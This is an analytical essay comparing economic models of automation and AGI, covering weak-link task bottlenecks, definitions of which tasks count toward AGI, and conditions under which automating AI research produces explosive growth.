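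In the bounded case, AGI's date depends on how complex the hardest task is and how fast the index grows. If the hardest task is 1,000 times more complex than the hardest that machines can do now, the index has to double ten times. That takes 20 years if the index doubles every two years, as chip performance does under Moore's law, and five years if it doubles every six months, as the compute used for frontier AI systems does.

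The unbounded case includes the path that Aghion and colleagues assumed, in which a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year. This happens if the index grows exponentially and complexity has a Pareto tail, so that every tenfold increase in the index automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks. Suppose the annual fraction is 1.7%, Jones and Tonetti's figure for the US private business sector, and the index doubles every two years. Each tenfold increase then automates about 11% of the remaining tasks. If the index started doubling every six months, AGI would still never arrive, but the annual fraction would rise to 6.8%, and at σ = 0.3 the growth this makes possible would rise from 2.4% to 9.7% a year.

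Korinek and Suh simulate a business-as-usual scenario with such a tail and two AGI scenarios, one in which f reaches 1 after 20 years and one in which it does so after five. They took those dates from a May 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and chose task distributions to fit. Growth in the AGI scenarios is around ten times as fast as in business as usual, most clearly in the five-year scenario. The simulations help us understand what would follow if AGI arrived by a given date, but they provide no evidence about when it will arrive.

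A fourth scenario combines a burst of automation, such as AI taking over much office work, with a long tail of harder tasks. Growth can therefore be fast for a while without AGI. A fixed supply of something essential, such as minerals, can also halt growth even after machines can do every task.

Growth can be explosive even when f approaches 1 slowly. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models automation that depends on data, which both improves machines at the tasks they already do and extends the range of tasks they can take on. The paper derives conditions under which automation stays partial or becomes complete in the long run. When it becomes complete, the human share of tasks falls as a power of time. For instance, the share might halve between years 10 and 20, halve again by year 40, and again by year 80. Growth is still explosive when the model also includes capital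 accumulation.

### The end value that decides the last task

In Jones and Tonetti's model, f is the share of tasks that machines actually do, and firms' choices determine it. Firms give a task to machines when machines' productivity relative to people's is higher than the cost of capital relative to the wage. The share counts every kind of machine, from tractors to chatbots.

The relative productivity of machines on task i is Q^θ × f(i). Q is the economy's stock of ideas, and θ measures how much more new ideas help machines than people. The function f(i), which is separate from the share f, describes how well each task suits machines:

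f(i) = (1 − i)^μ / (1 + μ₀ × (1 − i)^μ) + f̄

The first part falls from about 0.2 for the easiest task to zero for the hardest, so the value for the hardest task is f̄. If f̄ is positive, machines are at least slightly productive at the hardest task, and once wages are high enough it pays to use them for everything. If f̄ is zero, some task is always left for people, but the human share shrinks toward zero. If f̄ is negative, machines can never do the hardest tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's view, jobs that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

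They simulate all three possibilities and label them by the share of tasks never automated: 3%, 0% and −3%. A share can't literally be negative, so −3% stands for the case where f̄ is positive and automation is complete at a finite date.

These cases differ by a tiny amount in f̄. Jones and Tonetti list μ as 3.46 and μ₀ as 3.93, but they seem to have swapped the two values, since their results for growth and for capital's share of income follow only if μ is 3.93. At that value, leaving 3% of tasks to people forever requires an f̄ of about minus one millionth. The first part of f(i) was roughly 1,400 times that size at the edge of automation in 2023. An f̄ this small changes f(i) by a tenth or more only for about the last 5% of tasks.

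### How much machines already do

Nobody records what fraction of an economy's tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that had been essential in a sector for decades, and then to estimate how far machines had taken over each one over time. For the private business sector, the estimates were 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The human share therefore fell from 28% in 2000 to 19% in 2023, an average decline of 1.7% a year.

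GATE starts with AI able to do 10% of tasks in 2025, whereas Jones and Tonetti put the automated share, f, at 0.81 in 2023. Both figures can be reasonable because they count different tasks. GATE covers the work that people are paid for now, while Jones and Tonetti include work that machines took over long ago. If AI took over half the tasks people still did in 2023, f would rise only to about 0.9. A statement such as "AGI means 90% of tasks" therefore has no fixed meaning until we know which year's tasks are counted.

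By the same estimates, the US private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity from 1950 to 2023 if machines had kept improving but had not taken on any new tasks. This supports making the spread of automation the driver of growth in the model.

The last component is feedback. A fixed fraction of output funds research, which adds to the stock of ideas. New ideas improve machines, better machines perform more tasks, and the resulting output funds more research. New ideas become harder to find as the stock grows.

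### Growth at the historical pace

In the first calibration, machines' productivity on a given task grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, which is the gap estimated for the private business sector since 1950. People's productivity grows 0.5% a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. In the 29 March 2026 version of the paper, annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075.

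The three cases are indistinguishable for about 75 years because the end value of f(i) starts to matter only when people do about 5% of tasks. The human share falls by 1.7% a year, so it takes about 78 years to drop from 19% to that level. After that, machines take over every task and growth explodes if f̄ is positive, but with a 3% remainder, growth eventually falls toward the rate at which people improve.

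Jones and Tonetti also write that income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. That date is probably a slip, because if growth rises steadily to 2.5% by 2075, income is only 7 or 8% above trend in 2060 and reaches about 13% in the mid-2070s.

The long-run outcome in the middle case, with f̄ at zero, depends on a number called Φ. It measures the strength of the feedback from income to research and back to income:

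Φ = (long-run response of ideas to research) × (response of income to ideas)

When Φ is below 1, each round of feedback is weaker than the last and growth settles at Φ × n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If Φ is 1 or more and the population is growing, growth never settles. The historical calibration puts Φ at 0.95, so with population growth of 1% a year, economic growth approaches 19% a year extremely slowly. On these figures, growth in the middle case never passes 30%. Only the full-automation case has an acceleration date, which is after 2100.

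The 19% estimate is very sensitive to how Φ is calculated. A shortcut in the same paper, based directly on the measured speed of automation, gives a Φ of 0.98, which implies long-run growth of 42%. If ChatGPT's answers overstate automation and the true speed is half as high, the shortcut gives 0.57 and growth of about 1.3%, slower than today. In their January version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers were likely to change. In that version, the feedback was strong enough for a growth explosion even in the middle case, yet income was only 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% by 2060. The forecast of slow growth over the next few decades has therefore changed much less between versions than the forecast of long-run growth.

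### Growth at the computer sector's pace

In the second calibration, machines across the whole economy improve as fast, relative to people, as they have in the computer sector. Their advantage grows by 9.5 percentage points a year, and the human share of tasks initially falls by 4% a year. In May 2026, Jones presented updated figures for this case under the name "Moore's Law Everywhere". The table's growth rates for 2050 are estimates from the income figures, and its trend is constant growth of 2%.

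| Year | Growth, March version | Growth, May figures | Income relative to trend, March | Income relative to trend, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of simulation | 4.2% | 4.7% | 1 | 1 |
| 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 2050 | about 19% | about 40% | 7.4 | 23.5 |

In the March version, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Extending the same curve puts the acceleration date at about 2054 in the March version and about 2048 in the May figures. Both simulations start around 2020 with growth at more than twice the actual rate, so their results are safer to read as durations than as calendar dates. Growth passes 30% roughly 30 years after machines everywhere begin to improve at the computer sector's pace.

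A rough calculation from the March figures suggests that people would do only about 2% of tasks by the acceleration date. This agrees with Jones's claim that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. On this path, a permanent remainder of 3% would therefore probably keep growth below 30%.

An even newer version seems to exist. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a blog post from July 2026, cites the same 13% growth by 2040 as the May figures, but a σ of 0.2 instead of 0.3. Lowering σ alone would slow growth, so other inputs must have changed too.

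### How much a remainder holds back

A remainder limits how high output can go, but not necessarily how fast it grows on the way. In the March calibration, cutting the human share from 19% to 3% with unlimited machines would raise income per person about 18-fold, not counting any improvement in people. Growing that much would take eleven years at 30% a year, so an economy that automated quickly could have a decade of explosive growth without ever reaching AGI. The 3% matters so much at the computer sector's pace because growth builds up gradually at that pace, and most of the 18-fold gain has happened by the time growth nears 30%.

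The gains look far smaller when the set of automated tasks is fixed. Jones and Tonetti consider a case where machines do certain tasks in unlimited quantity and nothing else changes. Output then rises to the ceiling without reallocation from the first section, with f replaced by those tasks' share of spending. At σ = 0.3, unlimited software, which is about 2% of the US economy, would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited cognitive labour, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, would raise it by just under 19%.

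The published version of Jones's essay reaches nearly the same result with different parameter values. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), replacing all cognitive labour, now put at 50% of inputs, raises output by 19%. That figure requires a σ of 0.2; with σ still at 0.3, the gain would be 35%. The effects of the larger task share and the lower elasticity happen to offset each other, so the agreement between the two results isn't evidence that the number is robust.

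"Nothing else changed" is also a strong assumption because it leaves the replaced workers idle. If they could do the remaining human work as well as the people already doing it, the gain in the March version would be about 48%. The 19% is a one-time gain that assumes no new capital, no new ideas and no new jobs for the people whose work AI takes over, so quoting it as the effect of AGI on growth without saying so would be misleading.

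### Objections to the slow forecasts

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the model explains past growth well but contains little that is specific to AI. He wrote about the January version, but most of his objections also apply to the later versions.

One objection is that innovation in the model has no direction. A single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, whereas real companies have strong reasons to work on whichever tasks are holding output back. But companies had the same reasons in the past, so the historical pace of automation already reflects a good deal of directed research. The objection is stronger if AI makes it easier than before to aim research at bottlenecks. Even then, money and attention may not be enough. Jones gives self-driving cars as an example of how long one such task can take, since more than 20 years have passed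 since a 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

Coey also proposes adding digital workers as a third input, with their own productivity on each task and a stock that grows through investment in AI. This would let the economy build substitutes for slow-growing human labour. The mathematical change is fairly small, because capital in the model already accumulates and can already replace people one task at a time. Digital workers would add a different f(i), one that could rise for many tasks together. They would remove the last weak links only if they had some productivity at the very last tasks, which again depends on f̄.

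His third objection is that the model leaves out the feedback from AI that directly improves AI. In the model, better machines speed up research only by raising the output of the whole economy, a fixed share of which pays for more research. This omission seems to be the most serious, since the feedback could speed up automation long before output rises.

Coey also doubts that AI will leave the research process unchanged. In the March calibration, a 1% increase in research eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of a percent. If AI raised that response from 0.33 to just 0.35, Φ would reach 1 and even the historical calibration would become explosive. The explosion would develop very slowly, so this affects the long run much more than the next few decades. He also suggests that people and AI may do bottleneck tasks together, in which case better machines would make people more productive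 at the tasks that limit output.

Jones and Tonetti do not seem to have replied to Coey directly. Their March version came out 18 days after his post, and its computer-sector calibration partly addresses his complaint that decades of old data are a poor guide to recent AI. It kept the single stock of ideas and the indirect feedback. They describe their two calibrations as extremes, with reality somewhere in between. The historical one is a sensible lower case, but for the reasons Coey gives, the computer sector's record doesn't set an upper limit on what AI could do.

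Bayesian Investor disagrees mainly about the model's inputs. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks robots will do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030. He reads the historical calibration as putting that in the 2040s or later, and notes that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect recent AI. His evidence that progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones is thin. Still, he believes the same model would produce his forecast with his own assumptions, which suggests the weak-links structure is compatible with very different dates.

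Conversable Economist points out that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, antibiotics and computers. This is good evidence that partial automation doesn't cause a sudden acceleration. It doesn't show whether machines will eventually do all tasks, because those technologies raised the machine share to only about 81%, and at that level a path to full automation still looks the same as one that permanently leaves some tasks to people.

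## Which tasks the milestone covers: cognitive, physical, new and actually deployed

Davidson's model and *GATE* both place AGI at 100% of tasks, but Davidson counts the cognitive part of the work that people did for pay in 2020, while *GATE* counts all human work, including work that would need a robot. Both models track what AI could do, which may be well ahead of what companies use it for. These choices can move the acceleration date by years even if T, the automation curve and σ stay the same.

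### Cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" automate

The *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This includes much of what manual workers do, such as a plumber looking at and listening to the problem, choosing a plan, and deciding what to do from second to second. The definition excludes only the physical labour.

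Davidson weights tasks by 2020 earnings. He fixes the year because tasks that machines do cheaply lose value relative to the tasks people still do, so automation changes the weights.

AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations could profitably do the necessary engineering and reorganise their work around it, and could finish within a year if they made this one of their priorities. A task can therefore count before anyone has handed it over to AI, but not if handing it over would take five years of restructuring.

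AI can "readily automate" a task only if there is also enough runtime compute to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. If the former email writers have become programmers, AI needs more compute to replace all the programmers. The definition ignores the price of running AI, because Davidson expects AI to be cheaper than people almost as soon as it can do a task. When he wrote, chips with roughly the computing power of a brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. He allows that the first system able to do a task might be much more expensive.

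Although the definition excludes physical labour, the model doesn't represent it separately. Every task is either cognitive or done by capital, and Davidson bases his estimate that automating 20% of tasks is worth $10 trillion a year on all wages. He acknowledges that the estimate is a bit high. So in the model, no human work limits output once AI does all cognitive tasks.

Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at a third of the economy, or roughly half of all labour. If people keep doing the physical half, f stops at 0.5. At Davidson's σ of 0.67, the labour composite can then rise at most eightfold, or fourfold if office workers can't move into physical jobs. An eightfold rise is growth of 52% a year over five years, but only 23% a year over ten. If cognitive automation is fast, growth could therefore pass 30% before capable robots arrive and then fade. If it is slow, the acceleration probably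 won't happen until the robots arrive.

### All human work, without robots

Tasks in *GATE* differ only in complexity, so bricklaying and contract review are on the same scale. Epoch AI considered separating manual from cognitive work, but found no good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or of how robots would turn compute into work. It acknowledges that AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world.

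GATE makes little allowance for this in its value of T. That value comes from the same brain comparisons as Davidson's and is only half an order of magnitude higher, which twelvefold annual growth in effective compute would cover in less than six months. An estimate based on the brain includes the computation needed to control a body, but not the time needed to design and build millions of robots. GATE's acceleration date is therefore probably earlier than it would be if the model included robotics.

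Users can raise T to allow for robots, but this also raises the start of the ramp and so delays simple office tasks. To delay only the physical tasks, users would also have to widen the gap between the start of the ramp and T, and even then the model would treat physical tasks as the most complex.

### A separate requirement for each task

Economist Pascual Restrepo avoids a single scale altogether. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives every task its own compute cost, α. The amount of work done on a task is:

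Work = human labour + compute used on the task / α

If α is infinite for a task, no amount of compute is enough to do it. AGI means that α has become finite for every task, so the milestone consists of a date for each task and the amount of runtime compute the task then requires. T measures training compute instead.

The list includes physical and social work. For physical work, Restrepo treats compute as a bundle of computation and energy, and assumes AI can control whatever machines it needs. For work such as therapy, he argues that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, so α is high but finite.

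AGI in this sense makes it possible to automate every task, but not necessarily worthwhile. Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of transition. If compute is plentiful, machines take over each task as soon as someone finds a way to automate it, and output can jump. If compute is scarce, a known method may go unused for years, and the transition is gradual. When growth accelerates then depends more on the supply of compute than on the date of AGI.

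Even after machines perform every task that growth depends on, output grows only as fast as compute. If compute grows by 22% a year, output growth never reaches 30%. Automating science multiplies this limit by 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Growth would then pass 30% if β were below about 3.2.

Some tasks may never meet Restrepo's definition. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, give the example of athletes, whose work is valuable partly because a human does it. They suggest that AGI should require only a set of tasks large enough for output to grow without limit. This would bring the AGI date forward but wouldn't change growth, since the economy is the same under either definition. In models where σ is below 1, the date wouldn't change either, because every task is essential and the smallest sufficient set is the whole list.

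### How long physical work lags behind

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) uses separate costs to study the delay between cognitive and physical automation. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, though easy for people, can take far more computation than the mathematics and logic that people find hard.

Bara's example has one cognitive task, one physical task and a billion hours of human labour a year. Replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 FLOP, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21. Machines can take over a task once the world's annual compute is enough to replace all billion hours, which requires 10^23 FLOP for the cognitive task and 10^30 for the physical one. The world starts with 10^22 FLOP a year, and this grows at a continuous rate of 0.2, or about 22% a year. The waiting time is:

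Years = ln(required compute / starting compute) / growth rate

For the cognitive task, this is ln(10)/0.2, or 11.5 years. For the physical task, it is ln(10^8)/0.2, or 92 years.

If compute instead grows tenfold a year, the wait is one year for the cognitive requirement and eight years for the physical one, because they need 10 times and 100 million times the starting compute. The gap between them shrinks from 81 years to seven, even though the tasks are as hard as before.

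| Annual growth of compute | Cognitive task automated | Physical task automated | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 11.5 years | 92 years | 81 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 16.8 years | 14.7 years |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 8 years | 7 years |

Past progress was much faster than 22% a year. According to figures in Thompson and colleagues' paper, better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute for language models between 2014 and 2023, and more efficient hardware multiplied that by another 45. The combined gain was about a million-fold in nine years. At that pace, the seven orders of magnitude between Bara's tasks would take about ten and a half years, even with no increase in spending. But the algorithmic gains come from language models and may not carry over to robots, and Thompson and colleagues expect hardware progress to slow as chips approach physical limits.

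The starting figure in the example also seems to contain a unit error. Bara gives the world's AI computing capacity as about 10^22 operations per second, then uses the same number as a yearly total. A year has about 30 million seconds, so the yearly total should be around 3 × 10^29. With that correction, there is already enough compute for the cognitive task, and there would be enough for the physical task in less than six years, even at 22% growth.

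However, the labour figure of a billion hours is too low for a world economy, because it is the work of half a million people. For 3.6 billion people working 2,000 hours a year, the physical task would be 50 years away at 22% growth and a little over four years away at tenfold growth. The difference in computation between the tasks is also uncertain. Bara's ranges imply a difference of two to seven orders of magnitude, and the example uses seven.

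The example shows how separate thresholds affect growth, though 92 years is not a useful forecast. If σ is below 1, waiting for physical automation can delay lasting fast growth by up to the whole interval. In Bara's economy σ is 1, so growth can continue even if machines never do the physical task. If human labour stays constant, output then grows at half the rate of compute, about 10% a year in the slow case.

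The requirements can also change quickly. In 2025, Thompson and colleagues used ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, as an example of a domain that might need many orders of magnitude more compute. The best AI score was then 16%, compared with a human average of 62%. Later systems scored well above 16%. Abstract puzzles differ from physical work such as plumbing, but this improvement is a good reason to doubt any estimate that extrapolates a task's compute requirements from AI's current performance.

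### From what AI could do to what it does

Davidson calls the growth of AI's abilities "capabilities takeoff" and the growth of its effects "impact takeoff". His definition of "readily" allows a year for integration, but the model adds no delay when it calculates output.

Adding a delay moves the acceleration date later but may move the AGI date much less, because Davidson expects short delays in AI research and chip production, where companies face less regulation and don't have to win over distrustful customers. In his median results, growth passes 30% a little more than two years before full automation. If the rest of the economy took three years to adopt each new ability while AI research adopted it immediately, growth would instead pass 30% nearly a year after full automation.

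A delay in adoption can also make the acceleration sharper. Suppose AI becomes able to automate 20% of tasks in 2036 and 100% in 2040. If companies need five years to adopt the early systems but only one year to adopt the later, more capable ones, both milestones affect the economy in 2041. Davidson thinks something like this is possible because very capable AI might remove the obstacles to its own use. Otherwise, he expects the impact to come more slowly than the capabilities.

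GATE doesn't model the spread of AI through the economy, as Potlogea and Ho acknowledge. In the model, a shortage of runtime compute can delay automation, but regulation, slow reorganisation and unfamiliarity with AI can't. If these obstacles are important, the acceleration date is too early.

Cost alone could delay deployment for a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. As in Bara's example, the length of the delay depends heavily on how fast costs fall. Halving every year reduces costs by a factor of a million in twenty years, while a tenfold annual fall does so in six. The study is strong evidence against equating capability with deployment, but its estimate of decades depends on costs falling fairly slowly.

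### Tasks that do not exist yet

Davidson and Epoch AI both use a fixed list of tasks, which Davidson sets in 2020. If the economy creates new kinds of work during the transition, people may still have essential tasks even when AI can do everything on the old list. Korinek and Suh respond by defining tasks so narrowly that new jobs are only new combinations of them. Davidson accepts that the objection has some merit and offers what he calls a "dodge" in the *Takeoff speeds report*.

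He suggests treating an apparently new task as a new use for an old task that AI can't yet do. The model already makes such tasks more valuable as automation proceeds, and users can strengthen this effect by lowering ρ. They should also set T high enough to cover any new tasks that appear before AGI.

Lowering ρ and raising T both move the acceleration date later. Lowering ρ from −0.5 to −1 reduces the ceiling on output from eightfold to fourfold at 50% automation, and from 1,000-fold to 100-fold at 90%. At 100% there is no ceiling under either value, because no human tasks remain to limit output. If people still have essential new work after AI has mastered the 2020 list, only a higher T can represent it.

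New work can also favour AI, because companies may build entirely new workflows around tasks that AI already does. Davidson suggests raising ρ to represent this, which brings the acceleration forward. Both kinds of new work are likely, so it isn't clear whether a user should raise or lower ρ.

The critic who examined Davidson's code objects that the broader T depends on when AGI arrives, because it has to cover all the cognitive tasks that exist at that time, including new ones. To choose T, a user must therefore already have a view about when AGI will arrive, which is what the model is supposed to predict. The FLOP gap has the same problem. The critic concludes that anyone who expects important new tasks should stop using the model, because it is too complicated to check whether its other assumptions still make sense after such a change.

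This objection goes too far if AI progresses quickly. Suppose the largest training run is five orders of magnitude below T, and new tasks raise T by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AGI arrives after a little over six years, compared with five if T stayed fixed. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, as Davidson originally assumed, AGI takes 25 years instead of 13. The objection is therefore much more serious for long forecasts than for short ones.

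T could also fall over time. Davidson notes that automating one task often standardises the work around it, which makes neighbouring tasks easier to automate. For example, a company that has moved its records into one database can automate its invoicing with less capable AI. Davidson expects this effect to make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely. A sudden jump to full automation would need more capable AI, because none of the neighbouring work would have been standardised. A slow transition would gradually lower the requirements for the remaining tasks. He left this effect out of the model because his estimates of the requirements were already so uncertain.

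## AGI as automated research: sector shares and the speed of automation

A model with a single share of automated tasks for the whole economy can't describe a world in which AI does nearly all AI research while most other work has hardly changed. Something like that may already be happening. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the human share of tasks in the US private business sector fell by only 1.7% a year.

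Two models from 2026 focus on research and do not treat AGI as a single event. In one, each sector of the economy has its own share of tasks automated. The other covers only AI research and represents how fast the automated share of its tasks rises as AI improves.

### A share for each sector

In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) look for the combinations of sector shares at which growth becomes explosive in the theoretical sense, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. Their model covers the production of goods and services and three kinds of research: software research, which makes algorithms more efficient; hardware research, which makes chips better; and general research, which raises productivity everywhere else.

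Within each sector, σ equals 1. If AI does a share f of the tasks, 1% more digital workers therefore raises the sector's total work by f%, however many digital workers there already are, so adding digital workers can increase total work without limit.

Each kind of research also has a parameter β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. To keep progress at the same pace, research effort has to rise by β% for every 1% improvement in the technology. A permanent 1% increase in research effort therefore raises the technology by 1/β% in the long run. The values, taken from published estimates, are 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research.

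We can derive the condition by following a 1% increase in effective compute around the economy:

- Software research gets f(software)% more input, so algorithms eventually become f(software)/1% more efficient.
- Hardware research gets f(hardware)% more input, so chips eventually become f(hardware)/0.2% better.
- Production of goods eventually rises by f(goods)%, once the stock of ordinary capital has grown in proportion.
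- General research eventually raises productivity by f(general)/3.1%. Output rises by more than that, because extra output also pays for extra capital, so we divide by labour's share of income.

Better algorithms, better chips and a larger output to spend on chips all add to effective compute. If the initial 1% leads to more than another 1%, every round of feedback is larger than the last and growth explodes:

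f(software)/1 + f(hardware)/0.2 + f(goods) + f(general)/(3.1 × labour's share) > 1

If labour receives 60% of income, the weights on the four shares are 1, 5, 1 and about 0.54.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Sum of the weights | Share at which growth explodes |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 7.54 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
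| Software research only | 1 | 100% only just reaches the threshold |

In the last row, software research is fully automated and nothing else is. Each round of feedback is then exactly as large as the one before, so this case sits on the boundary between progress that speeds up and progress that fades.

Growth rises well before the threshold. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, estimates that automating 8% of tasks in every sector doubles the economy's long-run growth rate. A simplified calculation with the weights above gives about 7%. The column also gives a task in hardware research about ten times the effect of a task in goods production. With the weights above, it has five times the effect of a task in goods production and about ten times the effect of a task in general research, so the column may mistakenly refer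 to goods production instead of general research.

### Why the thresholds are so low

Hardware accounts for two-thirds of the total weight. Its β of 0.2 reflects decades of rapid progress in chips, which may not continue as chips approach physical limits. If β for hardware were 1, as it is for software, the threshold for equal automation would rise from 13% to 28%.

Hardware is also the slowest part of the loop. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on software, because a developer can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, while making better chips usually requires waiting years for new factories. The condition doesn't account for these delays, so much acceleration could take a long time to arrive if the threshold is passed mainly through hardware research.

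For software, β may not be 1. Davidson earlier called its inverse, 1/β, the returns to software research and put it at 1.25. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1/β by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that range from 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. At 1.2, automating 83% of software research would be enough for an explosion without automation elsewhere, and at 1.9, 53% would be enough. An older estimate from computer chess is 0.83, at which even full automation of software research wouldn't be enough.

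Anthropic's 26% describes one leading company, and work that AI finishes under high-level supervision may not correspond to a share of tasks in the model. If 26% were nonetheless the share for software research everywhere, AI would have to do about 11% of tasks in each of the other sectors for growth to explode. Nobody has a comparable figure for chip design.

The most important assumption is σ = 1, because it removes weak links. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this in the column and call such bottlenecks an important part of the economics of AI. The 13% is therefore best read as a lower limit, and it isn't comparable with the shares in *GATE*, which includes weak links.

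### From a condition to a date

The condition determines whether growth will explode, but not when. As in Aghion and colleagues' Type II explosion, the time until then depends on the strength of the feedback, φ, and on the starting growth rate. With φ at 0.05, a quantity that starts out growing by 3% a year takes almost 700 years to become infinite, while one that starts out growing twelvefold a year takes about eight. Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy just above the threshold may need many decades to reach the explosion.

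In a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI, where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, the model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. Inserting these shares in the condition gives 1 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 1.33. Software research alone brings the economy exactly to the threshold of 1, and the other sectors raise the total above it. Automating 5% of hardware research accounts for three-quarters of the excess, so the result depends a good deal on the same β of 0.2.

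The six years start when the shares reach these values. If software research were fully automated in 2028, the singularity would come by 2034, and if that took until 2040, it would come by 2046. The simulation also keeps σ at 1, so weak links don't slow growth.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a different reason not to take the singularity literally. In these models, feedback is continuous, as if each tiny improvement in AI immediately sped up the next. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and proves that a singularity requires it to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period.

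Whether feedback is continuous or arrives in steps can make a large difference. Suppose AI's ability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square. With continuous feedback, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If improvements instead arrive in steps that each take one unit, ability is 2 after the first step, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth, about 3.3 million. This is still much faster than exponential growth, but ability never becomes infinite.

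Ord also describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI takes over the work of improving computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. If every doubling in Solomonoff's model must take at least three months, the first four take 3.75 years, and speed then grows at a constant 16-fold a year.

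This is a strong objection to treating the end of the six years as a real date, though probably nobody in the field expects infinite output. It matters less for the acceleration date, because output growth passes 30% a year long before output becomes infinite. A continuous model also leaves out the length of the early cycles, which could still delay the acceleration date.

### How fast automation must advance when tasks are weak links

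When σ is below 1, each 1% increase in digital workers adds less to a sector's total work as their number grows. Suppose AI does 13% of a sector's tasks and σ is about 0.61. If each automated task gets as much work as each human task, 1% more digital workers raises the sector's total work by 0.13%. If each automated task gets 100 times as much, the same increase adds less than 0.01%. The share in the explosion condition is still nominally 13%, but it now has almost no effect. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening".

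However, they find that growth can still explode if AI takes on new tasks quickly enough. Under the formula for the labour composite, this means that the ratio of automated to human tasks, f/(1 − f), has to grow by (1 − σ)% for every 1% increase in the number of digital workers per person, so that the automated tasks keep their weight.

| Share automated now | Share needed after a tenfold rise in digital workers, σ ≈ 0.61 | Share needed after a tenfold rise in digital workers, σ = 0.3 |
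|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 83% |
| 90% | 96% | 98% |

If automation keeps this pace, the sector's total work eventually grows as fast as the number of digital workers, just as it would if AI did every task. People always keep some of the work, but their share of each new round is too small to slow growth.

If automation is slower, the tasks that still need people limit growth. With a constant speed of automation, as in Aghion and colleagues' main example, growth can be steady but not explosive, however many digital workers there are. Explosive growth requires automation to speed up as AI improves.

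Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and Korinek, treat the result as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion. They add that researchers lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks will slow progress.

### A human share that shrinks but never disappears

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026 by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, tries to supply such data for AI research. It examines whether AI could cause a self-sustaining acceleration in its own progress while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Tadepalli calls this a software intelligence explosion. The model does not include output or the rest of the economy.

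Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Such a model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI either can or can't do a given research task, and extra copies don't help with a task it can't do.

If A is the level of AI technology, the share of research tasks that only people can do is:

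1 − f = A^(−μ)

The exponent μ, which is unrelated to the μ in Jones and Tonetti's model, measures how quickly better technology extends the range of tasks that machines can do. If μ is 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in technology cuts the human-only share to a tenth of its previous value. The share never reaches zero, so AGI never arrives in this model if it is defined as doing every research task.

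Technology also makes AI more efficient at tasks it can already do. The number of digital researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run is proportional to A^η. Better work on those tasks also counts as greater efficiency, because Tadepalli treats one excellent piece of work as equivalent to several adequate ones.

Research needs both kinds of progress. A hypothetical company has 1,000 human researchers and σ of about 0.61. The table gives its total research capacity, measured in human researchers, if it assigns people and AI to tasks as well as possible.

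| Share of research tasks AI can do | With 10,000 digital researchers | With 100,000 digital researchers | With unlimited digital researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,300 | 5,400 | 5,800 |
| 90% | 11,000 | 68,000 | 345,000 |
| 99% | 11,000 | 101,000 | about 120 million |

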